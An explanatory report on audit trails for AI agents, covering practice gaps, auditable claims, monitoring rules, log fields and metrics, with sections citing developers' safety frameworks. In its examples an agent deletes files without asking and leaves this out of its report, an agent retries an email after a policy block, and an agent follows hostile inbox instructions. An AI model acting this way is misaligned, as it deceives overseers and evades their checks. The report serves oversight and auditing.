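# Logs and audit trails for AI behaviour and safety procedures

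## What logs record and what they are meant to show

A log is a time-ordered record of events in a system or an organisation. An audit trail is a log that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can later check what happened. Banks and airlines have kept audit trails for decades. Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have reason to keep them, because they state rules, for example that the system will not send customer data outside the company, that a committee will approve each release, or that a person will look at each alert. Checking whether practice matches those rules requires evidence about single cases, which most published documents do not describe. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, point out that documents such as model cards (short published descriptions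 of a model, its uses and its test results) are snapshots of one moment. A per-instance record covers one agent run, one evaluation or one approval, so a reader can compare it with the rule.

### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs any tool calls in it, passes the results back to the model and usually writes the log. The transcript is the record of one run and contains the prompt, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. Many models reason in text before they answer or act. This reasoning is called the chain of thought, and a transcript may omit it.

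Suppose an operator asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed and repair it, but to ask before deleting anything. These instructions are the prompt, the first entry in the transcript. The agent then makes a tool call, a command that checks free disk space, and the result shows that the disk is full. The agent issues another command, which deletes a folder of old archives, and the system confirms the deletion. In the last entry, the agent tells the operator that the backup works again. This reply is accurate but omits the deletion, so the operator would have to read the rest of the transcript to learn that the agent deleted the folder without asking.

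### Conduct and procedure

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a less tidy case than the backup example, also about what an AI system did. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. A log with little detail would show that the agent queried the records and sent the email. In the fuller version, a policy check had blocked a first email, the agent had tried again with changed content, and a person had approved the second attempt. Without those steps in the record, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check.

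Logs can also record whether people and software carried out a stated procedure, meaning a safety rule that an organisation has written down and says it follows. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system that introduces an assistant for drafting visit notes and follow-up plans. Its clinical leaders approve a limited rollout in adult primary care and state in writing that they expect clinicians to review and edit all suggestions. Months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them from visits where the clinician had used the assistant. A complete transcript of the assistant's output would not show whether anyone had reviewed it. The investigators also need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits, and which approvals accompanied the expansion beyond the early adopters.

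Investigations will often need both kinds of record. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to establish which version of the model was live and with which settings, and also who approved that deployment and whether anyone pushed through an emergency change. They write that in many current deployments such information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. This is a general observation, not a survey result, but it is plausible because engineers keep technical records to reproduce their work, and a committee's reasons for signing off do not help them do that.

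### Why practice departs from the written rule

In this report, a practice gap is the difference between a stated procedure and what people or systems actually did. Safety science has an ordinary explanation for such gaps, and that explanation applies to a great deal of honest work, although someone who finds a gap in a log may suspect dishonesty.

*Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) distinguishes work as imagined, how people assume work should proceed, from work as done, how it proceeds in a given case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the idea to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He argues that a procedure presupposes conditions as well as actions. Its writer has to imagine the staffing, equipment and time available, usually in advance, from somewhere else and with partly outdated information. People who plan their own day quickly notice when the plan fails and adjust it,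 but people who write procedures for others mostly lack that feedback. Hollnagel grants that chip and pharmaceutical plants can, at considerable cost, hold conditions steady enough for work as done to come close to work as imagined. He considers this unattainable in most other industries, and perhaps undesirable.

PSNet's patient safety interview *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019) describes nurses in Australia who were supposed to take computers on trolleys everywhere. They could not take the trolleys into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds. A log of trolley positions would have shown a breach at every sterile room, even though the rules were at fault. Hollnagel also describes how people under everyday pressure give up some thoroughness for efficiency, or some efficiency for thoroughness.

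Some gaps are still harmful. Hollnagel says only that a gap may or may not be a problem, and he wants managers to keep the variation within acceptable limits. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams recommend the two concepts because they allow a comparison of expected and actual work without insisting that one is right and the other wrong. That stance suits a hospital trying to improve its own wards better than it suits an outsider. If a developer states that a person looks at each alert, and in practice nobody does, then anyone who relied on the statement has a false belief about the system's safety, however understandable the reasons. Good faith affects how much blame is due, but not whether the gap exists, which a log can help establish.

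Gaps can also widen slowly. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident partly by what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In his account, everyone behaved much as theory would predict. He built the concept from this accident, so it describes a mechanism to look for, with no estimate of how common drift is.

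The details matter for anyone who wants to detect drift from records. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct several departures from the expected routine, and two of them would look quite different in a log:

- The written order required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered. The helicopters went in first. They had an official exception, because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. A reader who compared entry times with the written order would count a violation, and only a record of the exception would correct the count.
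- Controllers on the radar aircraft normally passed a flight from the en-route controller to the controller for the zone. For helicopters, crews had got into the habit of skipping this, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the boundary and two handovers per trip seemed inefficient. No written procedure for handling helicopters in the zone existed, so there was little to compare the habit with. It appeared safe until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

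Snook attributes the missed handover to a computer failure that hindered communication between the two controllers, but Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat next to each other. Other points were even harder to resolve because the lead pilot forgot to turn on the tape that would have recorded his display. Investigators had to depend on the testimony of pilots who faced possible charges of negligent homicide and whose explanations changed significantly within a week.

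### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

Monitoring, one of three activities closely related to logging, means acting on events as they occur. A monitor is a program or model that reads agent activity and raises alerts, and some systems can also hold an action back. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A test on 48 chosen attacks is weak evidence of how Aegis would perform against attackers who adapt. The delay is more relevant here because Aegis also records each call and decision, and the test suggests that such records need not slow an agent noticeably. Even when a system blocks harmful actions as they occur, checking compliance afterwards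 depends on the record.

Evaluation means testing a system under set conditions. ToolEmu, a test by Ruan and colleagues that Nian and colleagues discuss, uses a language model to imitate the tools an agent would call, so that researchers can look for risky behaviour across 36 sets of high-stakes tools without real consequences. The results are evidence of what an agent tends to do, but they cannot establish what it did for a particular customer. Evaluations also produce transcripts, which can support or undermine a developer's claim that it ran a certain test before release.

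An audit judges conduct against a criterion that comes from outside the log. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, define an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the regulations, plans and procedures that apply to them. They take this definition from an engineering standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditing, the process of reconstructing behaviour and checking it against policy, from auditability, the property of a system that leaves enough trustworthy evidence for this, and accountability, the goal of being able to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Plenty of software already traces what agents do, mainly so that developers can find faults, but this does not automatically make a system auditable. Dong and colleagues, who surveyed 17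 such tools, acknowledged that the traces may be missing links between steps.

### From robot recorders to agent audit trails

Early proposals to build audit records into autonomous machines borrowed from aviation. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and internal status. They considered it critical for discovering why and how a robot caused an accident, and doubted that the public would trust robots without it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) described in more detail what the recorder should store: what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its moving parts, its internal status, and the high-level decisions of its AI. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first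 draft of an open standard, covering near misses as well as accidents.

The recorder's storage is small, and new data overwrites old. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. This is enough after a crash, when everyone knows at once that something went wrong and when. It is poorly suited to checking whether a rule was followed, because someone may have broken the rule unnoticed four months ago, and the recorder keeps no count of how often anyone broke it.

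Two works from 2020 shifted attention from the machine to the organisation that builds it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and colleagues, identified a lack of traceable logs at every step from defining the problem to operating the system, and a resulting lack of accountability for developers' later claims about their systems. It also called audit trails "not yet a mature mechanism" for AI. By then, at least 63 initiatives had issued statements of AI principles, which critics found vague. Raji and colleagues proposed internal audits to check whether a company's engineering processes meet the standards it has declared. They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They based their model partly on the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to maintain design controls and a design history file holds the evidence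 that they followed them.

Raji and colleagues acknowledged that outside auditors are less subject to a company's internal considerations but can often see only the model's outputs. Employees can see the company's processes, but they work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues expected internal audits to produce documents that third parties could then examine. That helps only if the documents are sound, which outsiders have limited means of checking.

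The proposals of 2026 are more specific about what the records should contain. Ojewale and colleagues want one trail that links technical events, such as a training run or a deployment, with approvals, waivers and the reasons for them. Nian and colleagues object that this trail follows the life of a model and leaves out an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers to other agents, so it would not record an agent sending an email or deleting a file. An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 listed auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under that principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should design logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs and use them for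 alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep the trail coherent. The principle is non-binding guidance, whereas Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Ojewale and colleagues note, makes automatic logging a duty for providers of high-risk systems.

### Three questions for any log

A log is complete if it contains every event that should be in it. Completeness matters because a thousand compliant runs are weak evidence if the runs that broke the rule were never logged. Readers can rarely establish completeness from the log alone. Nian and colleagues note that when a step is missing, either it did not occur or it occurred and was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the measurement problem open.

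Integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, is only part of what makes a record true. For example, a clinician who clicks "reviewed" without reading the draft creates a false entry, and protection against tampering will preserve it.

Nian and colleagues consider a rule that an agent must get the user's approval before using a certain tool. Checking a log against this rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the matter undecidable. If the log has no field for approvals, the matter is undecidable however many events the log contains. In other cases, the rule itself is unclear. The health system in the earlier example expects clinicians to review and edit all suggestions, and its log might show that a clinician had a draft open for four seconds and then accepted it unchanged. The clinician clearly did not edit the draft, but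 whether four seconds counts as a review depends on a definition that nobody wrote down.

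## Turning a written rule into a claim that records can settle

More detailed logging would not have told the health system whether four seconds counts as a review. Somebody has to decide that, preferably before anyone opens the log, because a person who already knows about the four seconds can pick a definition to suit the result. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it fixes four things in advance:

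- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each record
- the decision rule, which states what findings lead to what verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this definition, whatever the records contain. The definition includes who writes the records because the value of an entry depends on who made it and who could have changed it. For example, an agent's own note that a person approved an email is weaker evidence than an entry in a separate system where that person signed in.

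The idea comes from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts, practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence before they accept a job. Zhao borrows this structure but leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters).

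The claim needs to name the version of the rule, because the same action can comply with one version and breach another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic's list of changes, version 3.2 of 29 April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. Choosing a reviewer without the trust's approval would therefore have complied with the policy in March but breached it in May.

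### Three verdicts

Many safety rules cover every case of some kind, so the claim to test is that every action in scope met the policy. Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim:

- It is contradicted when the records establish that one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. Where the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
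- It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conformed.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Nian and colleagues use similar outcomes for one action at a time. A claim about many actions is harder to support because the auditor also has to rule out unrecorded actions.

### The external email case

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a case whose records were invented for teaching. No agent ran, so the case demonstrates a way of reasoning but gives no evidence of how often real claims hold up.

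A firm uses an agent to read a folder on one legal matter, summarise it and email documents. It states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out.

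Three systems write the relevant records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway.

This version is weaker than the original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. A client who relied on the original might object to both changes, and it is better to discuss those objections before a leak occurs.

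In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The configuration lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The auditor can't settle the claim about March because a configuration doesn't record which emails were sent. For the same reason, a company can't prove that people approve its agent's emails by showing a settings page.

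State B adds records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved this grant for the same recipient and hash. The gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash, which it computed itself. The server's entry establishes the approval, and the gateway's entry ties that approval to what left the firm, so this email complied with P-7. The claim about March remains open until someone has matched every other delivery to an approval.

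In state C, the gateway delivered email tx-23 to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email, so the claim about March is contradicted. The user may well have wanted to send the email and clicked "confirm" in good faith, but P-7 requires an approval tied to a particular recipient and file.

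State D concerns email tx-31. The agent's log contains no reference to a grant and lacks the correlation identifier, which links entries about the same email in different logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A person may have approved the email, but the record that would have settled this no longer exists, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao argues that reporting a violation here would be an error, and that the auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

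This is fair to an honest firm that had an accident, but it means a firm does better by losing an incriminating log than by keeping it. Zhao leaves open for discussion who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. Writing the duty to keep the record into the policy is a partial remedy, because losing the record is then itself a breach.

### Why one exception outweighs many confirmations

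The auditor in the email case could stop at tx-23, but to support the claim, they would have had to match every March delivery to a grant. Zhao derives this asymmetry from a simple model in which the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. In the model, independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.

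Suppose the agent's log lists two emails for March, both with valid grants. These may be the only emails the agent sent that month, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and not logged it. The log would be the same in either case, so any decision rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

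Zhao's Proposition 1 concerns a policy that requires a grant for each action. If the records show an action in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant that covers it, then the verdict "contradicted" is correct in every history that fits those records. The proof assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party invents no records, so the recorded action must have taken place. A complete log would include any grant that covered the action, so the claim that the policy was followed is false, whatever happened to the other records.

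The assumption about invented actions is easy to accept here, since few firms would forge evidence of their own violations. Independence is harder to establish. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, but all three work for the same firm, so a client in a dispute with it might not trust the logs they export.

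### One missing field

The earlier example of a log with no field for approvals is one case of a more general result, Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* by Nian and colleagues. The proposition covers structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check. Such a rule is undecidable for a run if a field needed to decide it is missing from the records of every step that could help decide it. This follows because deciding the rule requires every needed field to appear in at least one of those records.

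The proof follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. It matters because one missing field can affect many rules. If the records have no field for approvals, an auditor cannot confirm compliance with any rule that requires approval. Later analysis cannot recover the missing information if it left no trace elsewhere. Nian and colleagues therefore propose measuring the fraction of an organisation's policies for which compliance can be determined from its records.

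Taken literally, the proposition is too strong for rules with several parts. If a rule requires both an approval and a reply within 24 hours, a timestamp can prove that the reply was late, and so that the rule was broken, even if the log has no field for approvals. But without that field, the log can't show that the rule was followed.

The result also does not extend to rules about meaning. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Even if the log contains every word of the agent's email, someone still has to judge whether a job title and a town are enough to identify a person.

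### Rewriting a monitoring rule

A fictional AI developer has this rule: "every agent run with internet access is screened by a monitor, and a person reads each alert within 24 hours". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly states that the company monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where it deploys them, and in "all internal deployments that use tools". To check "all", an auditor would need a list of those deployments and a definition of monitoring. To check "most", the auditor would also need a list of every other setting and a way to count settings.

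The fictional rule is more specific, but it still takes several decisions to make it auditable.

1. **Split the rule.** It contains two duties with different populations. A population is the full list of cases to which a rule applies and against which an auditor counts the records. Screening applies to runs, and reading applies to alerts. If the monitor is switched off for a week, it raises no alerts, and staff will have read all of them on time. Separate claims keep this from hiding the failure to screen.

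2. **Define the runs.** A run begins when the harness opens a session and ends when the harness closes it. If an agent starts another agent, that is a separate run. "With internet access" could mean that the settings allowed a connection or that the agent made one. If only the settings count, an agent that breaks out of a closed environment falls outside the rule, although its run is the one that most needs screening. This is a practical concern: OpenAI concluded from a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that it should not rely on closed environments alone to contain highly capable models. The developer therefore includes any run that could connect beyond the company network and any run that did.

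3. **Define screening.** A monitor might crash halfway through a run, or read the agent's final answer and skip the tool calls. The developer decides that a run counts as screened when the approved version of the monitor has processed the whole transcript and returned a result, either "alert" or "no alert", within one hour of the end of the run. The original rule had no deadline for screening, so a check six months later would have satisfied it.

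4. **Replace "reads".** A log can show that someone opened a page, but not that they read it. The developer requires an employee, signed in to a personal account, to open the alert and enter a decision with a written reason. This asks for more than a click, though a tired employee can still type "looks fine" three hundred times.

5. **Fix the clock.** The 24 hours start when the monitor creates the alert, and weekends count. For a claim about June, the decision log has to run to the end of 1 July, because staff have until then to deal with an alert from late on 30 June.

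6. **Name the records and their writers.** The scheduler, the software that starts the runs, lists each run with its network settings. The network gateway logs connections that leave the company. The monitor logs its results, and the alert system logs decisions. The infrastructure team runs the scheduler and the gateway. For the team that runs the agents, the gateway is a second writer, meaning a party outside the audited one that keeps its own record of the same events.

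With a decision rule added, the result is two auditable claims for June 2026:

| | Screening claim | Alert claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Monitoring rule, version 2, part 1 | Monitoring rule, version 2, part 2 |
| Population | Every agent run that ended in June and could or did connect beyond the company network | Every alert that the monitor created in June |
| Records and writers | Run list (scheduler), connection log (gateway), result log to 01:00 on 1 July (monitor) | Result log (monitor), decision log to the end of 1 July (alert system) |
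| Contradicted if | One run has no full result within an hour, and the result log is complete for that time | One alert has no decision from an employee within 24 hours, and the decision log is complete for that time |
| Supported if | There is evidence that no run is missing from the population, and every run has a timely result | There is evidence that no alert is missing from the population, and every alert has a timely decision |
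| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds; the auditor names the missing record | Neither condition holds; the auditor names the missing record |

Suppose the scheduler and gateway records together show 412 such runs in June, and the monitor's log contains timely results for 409 of them. If that log is complete, the other three runs contradict the screening claim. If the log has a two-hour gap and all three results would have fallen within it, the records can't settle the claim, and the auditor reports which two hours are missing.

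The alert claim gets a separate verdict. If an alert arrived at 18:00 on Friday 5 June and an employee closed it at 09:00 on Monday, it waited 63 hours. That delay contradicts the claim even if staff dealt with 300 other alerts within an hour.

That may seem harsh, but it follows from the word "each" in the rule. Financial auditors apply a materiality threshold in such cases, which lets them tolerate errors too small to matter, but Zhao's method leaves this out. A developer that expects occasional delays could instead promise decisions on 99% of alerts within 24 hours. An auditor would then need a reliable count of all alerts to calculate the percentage. Under either promise, readers would learn more if the number of alerts that missed the deadline were published with the verdict.

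The developer should make these choices itself, since they change what it is promising. Zhao advises operators to put each public claim into this form before publishing it, and advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before looking at any records.

### Sentences from published frameworks

Several AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they test their most capable models and control the risks. The commitments in these frameworks vary widely in how well records could show whether they were kept.

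Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Outsiders can check this from the dates on the published reports. The company also promises to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. A distribution record would show whether it did, but not how many recipients read them.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says that it conducts a critical capability assessment, which examines whether a model is capable enough to pose severe risks, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. An auditor can compare the dates of the assessment and the deployment. But a footnote allows Google to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, for example to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. An auditor who finds a deployment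 without an assessment therefore has to look for a record that the governance function accepted the risk.

Other commitments need only a little rewording. Anthropic promises to investigate "promptly" when employees report possible breaches of the policy. A case file could show that an investigation began nine days after the report, but not whether that was prompt, because the policy sets no deadline. Replacing "promptly" with "within five working days" would fix this. The same section promises the board quarterly updates on such reports. That commitment needs no rewording, because the board's papers could show whether the updates were given.

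OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company does not deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Records can establish when OpenAI deployed a model and which safeguards it had in place, but whether those safeguards were sufficient is a judgement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), released with the current version in April 2025, announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimized" means in practice. These requirements can narrow the judgement but not remove it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version was in preparation, so the requirements may soon change again.

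### Do checkable rules crowd out judgement?

Developers can reasonably defend such wording. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. In its recommendations for the industry, it therefore asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe. It concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. Google likewise expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" while the science is developing. Hollnagel similarly points out that whoever writes a procedure has to imagine the conditions in which others will follow it.

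Rewarding only what auditors can check would also give developers a reason to write easy commitments and drop difficult ones. The fictional developer could meet its 24-hour deadline every day even if its monitor missed every dangerous action.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. That is a good argument against promising a number merely because it is easy to audit, but outsiders still need records to find out which commitments a company follows.

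A rule can also leave a decision to people and still specify how they document it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices meet legal requirements, leaves whether a model has reached a risk threshold partly to "holistic judgment". But it says that OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

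An auditable claim based on this could be that every model OpenAI deployed in a given period has a justification recorded before deployment, with the names of the people who decided, the test results they had and the conditions they listed. An auditor could check all of this without judging the risk itself. If one of the conditions is later met, the auditor could also check the records, which should show whether anyone reconsidered the decision.

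Records can also reveal disagreement. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. If each step were recorded, an auditor could tell whether the leadership had overruled the group and what evidence the leadership had at the time.

None of this makes the judgement a good one. Anthropic plans to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, and says the review will not cover substantive outcomes. A company could therefore make a bad decision, document it thoroughly and pass such a review. But the records would give a critic who had access to them something specific to dispute, such as a worrying test result that the decision-makers had seen and discounted.

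## What to record about an AI system's behaviour

A developer's log may lack the field needed to check whether anyone followed a rule about approvals, even if the rule is precisely worded. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI workflows, to debug its product and meet the EU AI Act's logging duty. The traces showed what the system had done and which customer organisation had used it. They did not record who oversaw it, although for certain high-risk systems the Act requires a record of the people who verified the results. Adding this field would have required changes to the team's sign-in and logging systems, and it might have conflicted with data privacy.

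### One record, field by field

The table below shows an invented record of an agent's second attempt to send an email. A policy check blocked the first attempt, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-06-09, 14:03:27.512 UTC | When did this happen, and after what? |
| Run and parent run | run-81c4, started by run-7f20 | Which run acted, and which run started it? |
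| Model | Requested: assistant-large. Used: assistant-large-2026-05-14 | Which model chose the action? |
| Harness | Version 3.8.1 | Which software carried it out? |
| Tool | send_email | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Recipient j.ortiz@client.example, subject, full body text, no attachment | What exactly did the agent send, and to whom? |
| Permission | Email policy, version 2; approval ap-319 by user 5512 at 14:03:02 | What allowed the action? |
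| Attempt | Second; the policy check blocked the first (event 0004) | Had the agent already tried this? |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | What came of it? |
| Error | None | Did anything fail on the way? |
| Shared identifier | mail-60a7, also in the mail gateway's log | Where can a reader check this record? |

Accurate timestamps are needed to tell whether the approval came before the email. The approval system's clock shows 14:03:02, 25 seconds before the email. If that clock ran 30 seconds slow, the person approved the email about five seconds after it was sent. The draft international standard on AI logging, which circulates in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for documentation that justifies the accuracy and precision of timestamps.

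The model field has two values because a developer may request a model by a general name and get a particular dated version. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software vendor JFrog, records them separately. Without the version, nobody can rerun the case under the same conditions. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats the lack of a link between logs and version information as a defect in itself.

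The permission field should show an auditor whose authority the agent used, for what task, through which chain of delegation and within what limits. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request, so it isn't enough to record that the agent had a valid password or token. When one agent starts another, the parent-run field helps to rebuild the chain of delegation.

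Surapani and colleagues also want to trace the source of the content behind an action. If an agent follows hostile instructions in a message in its inbox, it uses its owner's authority on behalf of a stranger. A log of outgoing emails would show the harm but not its origin, so the run's earlier records should include what the agent read, in enough detail for someone to find the message.

Refusals need to be recorded carefully because the term covers several events: the model may decline a request, a policy check may block a call, or the tool itself may reject it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, gives each action one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. This separates a policy block from a technical fault. But a model that declines produces text and no tool call, so a harness that logs only tool calls will miss the refusal.

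The table also merges the call and the response for readability. Sharif writes a separate record for each and links them with an identifier, as do Kainan and Hershman. If the machine crashes between the two records, the first survives, and a reader can see that the agent at least tried to send the email.

### Measuring whether a log is good enough

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging whether an agent's records can support an audit. They derive these dimensions from what a verdict must contain: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted.

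The first dimension, action recoverability, has two metrics:

- **Action coverage rate** is the number of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the log, divided by the number of policy-relevant actions that occurred.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of the needed fields that the log preserves, averaged over the actions that left a trace.

Suppose a less thorough harness had logged the email run. The run has five policy-relevant actions, and an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each one.

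| Action | What the log contains | Needed fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Query customer records | Time and tool, but no arguments or result | 2 of 4 |
| Query an outside service | Time, tool and arguments, but no result | 3 of 4 |
| First email, which the policy check blocks | Nothing | Not covered |
| Approval of the second email | Time, approver and decision, but not the text approved | 3 of 4 |
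| Second email | Time, tool, arguments and result | 4 of 4 |

Four of the five actions appear in the log, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. Fidelity is (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The two scores measure different faults, since a log that lists every tool call by name and omits everything else has perfect coverage and a fidelity near zero.

The one missing action is the block, which the auditor most needs, but both scores still look respectable because the metrics give all actions equal weight. The metrics also require a full list of what happened, which a log with missing entries can't provide. A developer can calculate coverage in a test run with known actions, or estimate it by comparing the agent's log with a second writer's records.

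The other four dimensions apply to the same run:

- **Lifecycle coverage** asks whether the log shows the phases of the run. This run had four: gathering information, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. The log shows three, so phase coverage is 0.75. A second metric, the gap burden, measures how much is missing, here one step. A run with ten phases could have a coverage of 0.9 whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand.
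- **Policy checkability** is the share of rules that the log can decide. Suppose there are three rules: the agent queries only approved services, a person approves the text of each email, and the agent reports any block before it tries again. The log settles the first. It lacks the approved text for the second and the block for the third, so the share is one third. The companion metric is the delay between a violation and the moment when the log makes it detectable.
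- **Responsibility attribution** is the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain, from the component that acted back to the person or agent that began the task. A second metric gives the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover. If agent A hands a task to agent B, and B calls an outside service, a log that names only B has broken the chain.
- **Evidence integrity** has four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, entries linked by hashes so that changes show, and signed entries that an outsider can verify. The time and computing power needed for verification form the second metric.

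A run has to reach thresholds on the main metrics to count as auditable, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. A hospital and a travel agency would probably choose different ones. The argument for the five-part scheme is also informal, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove five dimensions are enough.

Nian and colleagues' measurements support parts of the argument. They used Agent Audit, a program that inspects code without running it, on six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems. It rated 269 of these as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They did not measure whether the six projects kept usable logs. They treat security as a precondition for trustworthy records, which is reasonable, but a project can have an unsafe tool and still record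 every call to it.

Aegis, the program that intercepts tool calls, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model, by comparison, typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis produced signed records but captured only part of the delegation chain.

A third set of experiments tested whether investigators can tell which agent wrote a text when the logs are gone, using statistical signals hidden in the text as each agent generates it. In controlled tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units in which models write, to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method may help to establish who wrote a passage, but not whether anyone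 approved an email.

The same group built the tools that produced all three sets of results, and all the systems were open source. Nian and colleagues also say they have not fully audited any one deployed system using all five dimensions.

### Tying a session to its outcome

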